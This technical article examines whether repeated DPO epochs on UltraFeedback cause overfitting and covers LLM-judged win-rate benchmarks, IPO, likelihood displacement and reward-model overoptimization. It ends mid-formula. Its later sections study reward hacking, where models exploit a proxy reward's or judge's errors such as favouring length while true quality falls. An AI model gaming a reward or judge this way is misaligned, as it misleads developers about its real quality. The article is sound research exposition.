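# Overfitting or improvement? Reading win-rate gains from repeated training on a preference dataset

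## Preference training, UltraFeedback and win-rate benchmarks

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers take a language model that already answers questions, show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, and adjust it towards the answer that a person or another model rated higher. They often measure the result with a second language model, called the judge model, which compares the new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the new model's answer.

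Developers can train on the same preference pairs several times, and each full pass is an epoch. The release of two open models in late 2023 started a debate about what the extra passes do. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model got its best chat scores after three epochs on a dataset called UltraFeedback, although by then the model ordered its training pairs almost perfectly. *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects newsletter post by one of the developers of Tülu 2, reports a similar rise in scores with the same settings for that model, which is ten times larger and comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The post also mentions that some people had begun to label Zephyr as "overfitting" in their evaluation tables, which its author found premature but not unreasonable.

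### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on pairs usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. When Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs without SFT, it reached only 4.76 on MT-Bench, a benchmark graded from 1 to 10, and struggled even with the chat format. It reached 6.64 with SFT alone and 7.00 with SFT followed by one epoch on preference pairs. A further round of SFT on only the top-rated UltraFeedback responses brought no gain (6.19), so in this experiment the improvement over SFT depended on comparing better responses with worse ones.

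The method they used on the pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older formulation of the problem. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is a language model with high expected reward that stays near its starting point, so the objective subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. That objective has an exact solution:

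$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, known as the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the two models and the pairs:

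$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols $y_w$ and $y_l$ stand for the chosen and the rejected response, $N$ for the number of pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model being trained. The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive when the trained model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as an implicit reward that the language model itself defines. The loss is small when this reward is much higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

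A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training moves the log-ratio of the chosen response to +5 and that of the rejected one to −15. With $\beta=0.1$ the term inside $\sigma$ is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. With $\beta=0.5$ the term is 10 and the loss is about 0.00005, so moving further would barely reduce it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters the loss implicitly, through the reference model. There is no separate penalty for drifting.

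Two properties of this loss matter after the first epoch. First, it never reaches zero, so pairs that the model already orders correctly keep changing the model in epochs two and three. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the update shrinks as the model gets the order right, but in the example above, with $\beta=0.1$, the weight has only fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12. Second, the loss depends only on the gap between the responses, so the probability of the chosen response can fall as long as that of the rejected response falls more. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, call this likelihood displacement and treat it as one of the known defects of DPO.

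The older method, which DPO shortens, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Then the language model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, again with a KL penalty. PPO therefore trains the language model on its own fresh responses, while DPO reuses the same stored responses at every epoch. DPO takes less compute because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on the same UltraFeedback pairs, starting from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. PPO averaged slightly higher across eleven benchmarks,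 at 62.2 against 61.0 for DPO.

### How UltraFeedback became pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the preference data in *UltraFeedback*, because human labels would have been too expensive at the scale they wanted. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and they varied the instructions to each model to get more varied behaviour. This produced 255,864 responses, with an average length of about 305 tokens. They deliberately included small and large models of the same family so that the same writing style would appear at several levels of quality, giving a model trained on the data less reason to confuse style with quality.

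GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of each grade, showed it all four responses to a prompt together to keep its standards consistent, and required a rationale for each score. The labels match human preferences only partly. A reward model trained on these scores alone picked the response that people had preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4 was among the four models sampled for a prompt, it also scored its own response.

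DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues converted these scores by taking the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picking one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring response, because they wanted more diversity and a harder training task. The conversion discards half of the responses and the size of the score gap, so a response that barely won and one that won by three points yield the same kind of label. They drew the rejected responses once, before training, so the second and third epochs repeat the same pairs as the first.

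Zephyr also departs from the DPO procedure described by Rafailov and colleagues, in which the reference model writes both responses in each pair. When that model is not available, they recommend using a reference model fitted to the chosen responses. Zephyr instead used its own SFT model, which was trained on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo and had written none of the responses in UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, used a very low peak learning rate ($5\times10^{-7}$) and processed 32 pairs per update, or about 2,000 updates per epoch. The released model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO.

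When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets from the same starting model, UltraFeedback with averaged aspect scores gave the best overall result, 61.0 against 56.8 before preference training. Instruction-following rose from 44.2 to 52.8, while factual knowledge barely changed (55.4 to 55.3). Cui and colleagues had also included the questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in UltraFeedback's prompts. The TruthfulQA scores of Zephyr and Tülu 2 are therefore contaminated, according to Interconnects.

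### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. A language model does the grading in each of them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805, single-turn | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | The same set | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, length-controlled by default |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | No baseline in the usual form | GPT-4 | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |
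| Arena-Hard | 500 hard user prompts | A version of GPT-4 | Another version of GPT-4 | Win rate |

In AlpacaEval, the tested model answers every prompt, and a judge compares each answer with the baseline's, in random order because judges tend to favour one position. The win rate is the average of these verdicts, with half a point for identical answers. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, version 2 uses the judge's token probabilities instead of its verdict, so a narrow preference adds less to the win rate than a clear one. The default metric is now the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression, described in *RainbowPO* (2024), to estimate the win rate at equal answer lengths.

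A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline model. On the original AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored 90.6% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which left little room to distinguish strong models. AlpacaEval 2 uses a stronger baseline, and the four DPO-trained 7B and 8B models that Chen and colleagues used for comparison had raw win rates between 6% and 32% on it. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

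*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. (Tunstall and colleagues count 160 questions, presumably by counting each turn.) In the form used for Zephyr, GPT-4 grades each answer separately and the score is the mean over both turns, so MT-Bench doesn't produce a win rate. Zheng and colleagues warn that grading answers separately may miss subtle differences that a side-by-side comparison would catch.

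Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the benchmark's developers took 500 hard prompts from the site and had GPT-4 compare each tested model's answers with those from a different version of GPT-4.

The main evidence for trusting such judges is their agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The AlpacaEval documentation gives a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings for Arena-Hard. The last two figures concern the ranking of different models, often of very different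 quality, so they don't show whether a judge can do the harder task of ordering two checkpoints (saved copies) from a single training run, which may differ by a few points.

Most of these benchmarks remain in use. Ivison and colleagues in 2024 still tested their UltraFeedback models on both versions of AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues in 2025 reported results on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, kept MT-Bench and Arena-Hard but used MiniMax-M3 as the judge and HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset with human labels, for the main training runs. Three papers are too few to show how common each combination still is, but they do show that a benchmark's name no longer identifies its judge, so a score from 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2023.

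### A win rate that rises with the epochs

Now take the case that started the argument. Interconnects reports that the AlpacaEval win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 rose by 5 points from the SFT model to the end of the first DPO epoch, by another 4 points in the second epoch, and marginally in the third. The team released the third-epoch model, "for mostly vibes reasons" in the post's words. Four points on 805 prompts amount to about 32 prompts on which the verdict went the other way, net. There are several ways this can happen:

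- **Better answers.** The later checkpoint answers more helpfully or more correctly, and other judges, other prompts and objective tests would confirm it.
- **Judge bias.** The model has moved towards features that the judge rewards but that are not themselves quality, such as length.
- **A shared judge.** GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, so training may have fitted the model to GPT-4's particular preferences.
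- **Noise with selection.** Each score contains some luck, and a team that reports the highest of several scores tends to report a lucky one.

All of these explanations can apply to the same gain. A rise of four points might include two points from better answers, one from added length and one from luck, but the benchmark would show only the total. Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its use of GPT-4 as the evaluator, because GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it and towards verbose answers that may be wrong. The Interconnects post suggests that GPT-4's double role could be a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

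Overfitting does not belong on the list because it describes how training went: the model fits its training pairs better and better while its fit to unseen pairs stalls or gets worse. One can establish this from the pairs alone, without running a benchmark such as AlpacaEval. A model that has overfitted in this sense may still give better answers than it did an epoch earlier, or it may only have become wordier in a way that GPT-4 rates higher. Its accuracy on the training pairs will look the same in both cases.

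## Overfitting to the training pairs

Overfitting shows up as a gap between the model's accuracy on the preference pairs it trained on and its accuracy on held-out pairs. The model gets a pair right if its implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. A wide gap means that the model has learned the labels of individual training pairs without getting equally good at judging new ones.

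Both accuracies are computed from the probabilities that the trained model assigns to responses in UltraFeedback, which other models wrote, so neither involves text that the trained model writes itself. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) shows how much this matters. The paper applies Zephyr's recipe to the SFT models behind Zephyr (a Mistral 7B) and the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, with different values of $\beta$. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

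| $\beta$ | Mistral, held-out accuracy | Mistral, score | Tülu 2, held-out accuracy | Tülu 2, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 14.03 | 77.3% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 13.29 | 77.8% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 16.06 | 76.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 16.25 | 75.8% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 12.36 | 75.0% | Degenerate text |

For Mistral, the lowest $\beta$ gave the best held-out accuracy and the worst score of the five. The Tülu model stopped producing usable text at that setting but still ordered 75% of the held-out pairs correctly.

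Part of the explanation is that the implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved since the start of training, so it can favor the chosen response even when the model still gives the rejected one a higher probability. Liu and colleagues also counted how often the chosen response had the higher probability. For Mistral, this was 43.5% of held-out pairs before DPO and 49.5% after it with $\beta=0.1$, while the implicit reward favored the chosen response in 71.8%. So for more than a fifth of the pairs, the model had moved in the right direction but still gave the rejected response the higher probability.

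### Zephyr's perfect training accuracy

Tunstall and colleagues plotted accuracy on training and test pairs for DPO runs of different lengths. Training accuracy was perfect after one epoch, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. One would expect this timing, because every pair in the first epoch is new to the model when it comes up, so training accuracy behaves much like held-out accuracy. From the second epoch on, the model is trained on pairs whose labels it has already learned from, which raises training accuracy but not held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy was about 72% when Liu and colleagues repeated the recipe with the same $\beta$, which suggests a gap of nearly 30 points.

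Tunstall and colleagues were surprised to find that this overfitting did no harm on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. But when SFT had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. They don't explain why, but this result means that extra DPO epochs are not always harmless, even with this dataset and base model.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of Zephyr, writes in the Interconnects post that Zephyr's results don't make clear whether longer training really changes the model, because researchers often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise. It is therefore safer to conclude that the extra epochs did no visible harm than that they helped.

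He sees some basis for the "overfitting" label that some people had given Zephyr, since DPO on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on benchmarks like AlpacaEval. Those people seem to have suspected that the benchmark made the model look better than it was, which is a different complaint from the one about training accuracy. The Zephyr paper's own evidence shows that the model overfit its training pairs, but that doesn't settle whether its AlpacaEval score overstated its quality.

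### Why DPO memorizes pairs

The margin $m=\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]$ is the amount by which the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's. The DPO loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and the pair's weight in the next update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$.

| Margin $m$ | Implied probability that the label is right | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
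| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

For pairs that the model already orders correctly, the shrinking weight is the only part of the loss that slows further updates. Outside the loss, the learning-rate schedule eventually ends training. Zephyr's developers also trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small. Training accuracy doesn't reflect updates made after a pair is ordered correctly, because the pair already counts as correct once $m$ is above zero.

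Large margins also require only small changes in token probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 5 requires a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios. A typical UltraFeedback response has about 300 tokens, and the log-ratio adds up over all of them, so the model can reach this margin by raising the probability of each token in the chosen response by roughly 8% and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected response by roughly 8%.

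The deeper cause is that UltraFeedback, once converted to pairs, has only one fixed label for each pair. The loss is therefore the same as if everyone had agreed, and it is lowest at an infinite margin, even if GPT-4 scored the two responses almost equally. If many people had compared the same two responses and 70% had preferred the first, the data would contain both labels, and the average loss would be lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.7$, or $m\approx0.85$. Beyond that point, the loss on the 30% of contrary labels would rise faster than the loss on the others fell.

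### The IPO argument and its remedy

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, placed this problem in a more general framework. They start from an objective that covers a whole family of methods:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the model's response $y$ to a response $y'$ from some fixed source, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains that choosing $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimum as DPO if the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function is 0.85 at $q=0.7$ and 4.6 at $q=0.99$, and it goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1. No finite KL penalty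 can offset an infinite gain, however large $\beta$ is. When labels are unanimous, the penalty therefore has no effect, and the optimal model gives the losing response a probability of zero. Labels are usually unanimous, according to *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024).

The older method with a separate reward model starts from the same assumptions but suffers less from overfitting. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues the explanation that the learned reward model is itself an important source of regularization, which DPO removes. A reward model that does not fit every label perfectly gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can balance. Interconnects takes the related view that PPO works best with a slightly underfitted reward model.

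The remedy is to choose $\Psi(q)=q$, which never exceeds 1. This gives identity preference optimization (IPO). *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss for one pair, here in the notation used above:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by exactly 5, and it rises if the difference grows further. At a difference of 50 the loss is $45^2=2025$, so training would reduce the difference. The DPO loss at a difference of 5 is still 0.474, and training with DPO continues to widen the difference.

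The argument about fixed labels follows from the mathematics. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still presents IPO as a response to overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It is less clear that IPO produces better chat models. The survey mentions an experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not, but it used a synthetic bandit, a toy problem of choosing among fixed actions, with no language model. Jiang and Huang (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO doesn't enforce the KL penalty properly either. The stored pairs and the reference model do not cover the same set of responses, so a loss on the pairs alone cannot control how far the model drifts on other responses.

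Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, tested both losses on a language model. They started from the SFT version of Zephyr, used a dataset labeled separately by people and by GPT-4 Turbo, and recorded the training loss and MT-Bench score after each quarter of the training. With the GPT-4 Turbo labels, the DPO loss fell from 0.212 to 0.018 while its MT-Bench score rose from 6.81 to 6.99. IPO's score fell from 6.58 to 5.13, well below the starting model's 6.75. Tuning $\beta$ on the human labels brought IPO up to 7.11, but DPO reached 7.18 with the same tuning.

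This is decent evidence that IPO needs tuning, but another experiment in the same paper makes it weak evidence that DPO benefits from fitting its pairs more closely. Devanathan and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. With half of the GPT-4 Turbo labels reversed, so that they carried no information about which response was better, DPO scored 7.08. With three quarters reversed it scored 6.98, practically the same as with correct labels. In this set-up, an MT-Bench difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is no evidence of how well the model has learned the preferences. They also didn't track held-out pairs, so by "no overfitting" in DPO they mean that the benchmark score did not drop.

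### Chosen responses that become less likely

The margin can also widen through likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability but the rejected one loses more. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Take two possible updates, with $\beta=0.1$:

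- The probability of the chosen response doubles to 0.8, and that of the rejected one stays at 0.1. The log-ratios differ by 0.69 and the loss is 0.659.
- The probability of the chosen response halves to 0.2, and that of the rejected one shrinks a hundredfold to 0.001. The log-ratios differ by 3.91 and the loss is 0.517.

The second update has the lower loss, but it also moves probability away from both responses, so all other responses now share about 0.8 of the probability instead of 0.5. The loss doesn't constrain which of them gain, and neither GPT-4 nor anyone else has compared them with the stored ones. As the rejected response's probability goes to zero, the DPO loss approaches its minimum even if the chosen response's probability falls, as long as that doesn't also go to zero.

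To check whether this happens in a real language model, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, but those of the rejected responses fell more steeply. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses also fell.

Training for a hundred epochs on a few hundred pairs is far from normal practice, but Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency in Mistral models they trained with Zephyr's ordinary recipe. Token probabilities on held-out UltraFeedback text generally fell. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and it lost more when $\beta$ was small. The models therefore wrote longer answers, with the average length rising from 205 to 359 at $\beta=0.01$. Interconnects describes falling rewards during DPO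 training as normal.

Cho and colleagues proposed a variant, Bounded-DPO, in which lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss only up to a limit. They compared the methods on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions designed to avoid the biases of judge models. For the small Qwen model, the total score was 23.0 after SFT, 25.3 after DPO and 27.2 after Bounded-DPO. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 72.7 and Bounded-DPO 74.3. They ran each configuration only once, so a lead of about two points is weak evidence. But DPO still improved on SFT here, so its tendency to lower the probability of chosen responses does not necessarily harm a model's ability to follow instructions.

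### Validation loss and the choice of checkpoint

In most of machine learning, the standard protection against overfitting is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on held-out data. This is less reliable for DPO, because the loss depends heavily on how confident the model is when it gets a pair wrong. For example, a model that orders 72% of held-out pairs correctly, with every margin at +1 or −1, has an average loss of about 0.59. If further training stretches all the margins to +5 or −5 without changing the order of any pair, accuracy stays at 72% but the loss rises to about 1.41, because each wrong pair now has a loss of about 5.

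Developers had already seen loss and quality diverge in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their SFT models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, yet further epochs still improved human ratings. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples. They found that perplexity, a measure derived from the loss of how poorly a model predicts a text, did not track the quality of the answers, so they selected checkpoints by hand. Both cases concern imitation, where the loss can penalize a model for favoring a good answer that differs from the stored one. They make a similar divergence in DPO plausible but don't demonstrate it.

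Liu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for DPO. They trained for three epochs, as Tunstall and colleagues had, but kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on UltraFeedback instead of the final one. With $\beta=0.1$, their Mistral model scored 14.03 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.42 for the released Zephyr. For the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, the corresponding scores were 9.38 and 9.20.

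Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss therefore didn't lower the score on this benchmark, and the small advantage could be luck. The comparison is between models from separate training runs, so it can't isolate the effect of the checkpoint. Lowering $\beta$ made a bigger difference, raising the Mistral model's score to 16.25. Tuning $\beta$ would probably improve this recipe's AlpacaEval score more than changing the number of epochs.

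In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) directly compared one epoch of training with two. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, using plain DPO and three variants. The first variant subtracts a constant from every margin, the second subtracts the difference between the two UltraFeedback scores, and the third uses that difference to give clear preferences more weight. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, an external set of preference pairs, and with UltraRM, a reward model that picked the better of two responses, with plain DPO as the baseline.

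| Training loss | Held-out accuracy, 1 → 2 epochs | RewardBench, 1 → 2 epochs | UltraRM win rate, 1 → 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15 → 68.36 | 75.46 → 73.33 | Baseline |
| Constant margin | 71.18 → 68.66 | 75.78 → 73.53 | 54.9 → 57.6 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.85 → 69.67 | 77.45 → 75.75 | 61.3 → 56.1 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.05 → 70.03 | 77.13 → 75.21 | 53.7 → 59.5 |

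Held-out accuracy fell by two to three points in all four cases. This is well beyond chance, since the reported uncertainty over six one-epoch runs was below 0.4 points. Accuracy on RewardBench also fell, so the loss was not confined to UltraFeedback's prompts. The win rates were mixed, with two rising and one falling.

These win rates warrant some caution. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, which is also the source of the training labels, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 test prompts. There is also no win rate comparing plain DPO after two epochs with plain DPO after one, which would be the closest parallel to Zephyr. Chittepu and colleagues concluded that a second epoch generally made results worse and used one epoch for all their baselines.

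Chittepu and colleagues' own method is another example of how higher accuracy doesn't always come with better writing. It learns from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and they tried two ways of sampling those judgments. One version ordered 80% of held-out pairs correctly and had an UltraRM win rate of 57.8%. The other ordered only 71% correctly but had a win rate of 62.4%, and it also did better on AlpacaEval 2. They suspect that the first version got many near-ties right at the expense of pairs with a clear winner. Accuracy counts both kinds of pair equally, but a model that learns mainly from clear differences may learn more about what makes an answer good.

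If held-out accuracy also fell during the second or third epoch for Zephyr and Tülu 2, the later passes did not make those models any better at recognizing which of two new responses GPT-4 would prefer. A win rate that rises at the same time probably comes from the model strengthening tendencies it had mostly learned in the first epoch, such as writing longer or more detailed answers. Whether that makes the answers better depends on how far the labels can be trusted when they favor such answers, and the gap between training and held-out accuracy does not measure this.

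## Overoptimization of a stand-in for quality

Overoptimization means pushing a stand-in measure of quality so far that true quality falls. Every preference method needs a stand-in, because people can't rate every response a model might give during training. In PPO the stand-in is the reward model's score, and in DPO it is the implicit reward. Both come from a limited set of comparisons, so they track true quality well on familiar kinds of responses but less well on unusual ones. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better answers. Later, more and more of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit the stand-in's mistakes.

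Comparing training pairs with unseen pairs on the same measure can reveal overfitting, while detecting overoptimization requires comparing the stand-in with true quality on the same responses. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a reward model has learned to score longer summaries higher, and PPO uses a new prompt at every step. The language model has no stored pairs to memorize, but its summaries can still grow until readers like them less. In the reverse case, Zephyr memorized the labels of its training pairs with no visible loss on its benchmarks.

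The standard experiment on overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They note that overfitting can be seen as a special case of overoptimization in which the stand-in is the score on a finite sample. In a side experiment, training the reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the true quality reached by optimizing against it, while a single epoch on four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result. This is only indirect evidence about extra DPO epochs, because the repeated training was applied to a separate reward model and not to the language model itself.

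### The gold-reward experiment

To see true quality fall, one has to measure it at many points during training, and human ratings would make this expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, the "gold" model, whose scores they defined as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth served as held-out data.
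2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. They were the stand-ins, or proxies.
3. PPO trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to get high scores from one of the proxies, without a KL penalty.
4. Both the proxy and the gold model scored the language model's responses as training went on.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. The same rise and fall appeared with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and picks the one with the highest proxy score from $n$ responses.

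Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The score is relative to the starting model, so $R(0)=0$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the measurements, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one developers set in the DPO loss. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much quality the model gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how fast that gain declines. With larger proxies, $\beta$ was smaller while $\alpha$ hardly changed. The formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

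The peak is where the derivative is zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

It is a maximum because the second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative. The curve returns to zero at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta)$, which is $e\approx2.7$ times the distance of the peak. As an example with invented constants, take $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, with the gold score in standard deviations:

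| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak. At a KL divergence of 16, less than a third of the value at the peak, the model already has 87% of the possible gain, so stopping somewhat early sacrifices little of the gain. But the location of the peak is sensitive to the constants. If $\beta$ is 0.22 instead of 0.2, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 55 to one of 32. Developers can't look up a safe KL divergence in advance, and estimating the constants requires gold scores, which they lack in practice.

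Random error in the proxy does not explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A decline requires something else, such as errors that grow as responses become less like those in the comparisons. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy gives higher scores to length even well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to be the main cause of the decline, though they didn't test it separately.

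They also found that, in this setting, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would. They caution that this result could depend on their hyperparameters. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods, since PPO used far more of it than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement.

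### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with newer models to measure how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy.

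That peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is very slow. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted practically as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed:

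$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

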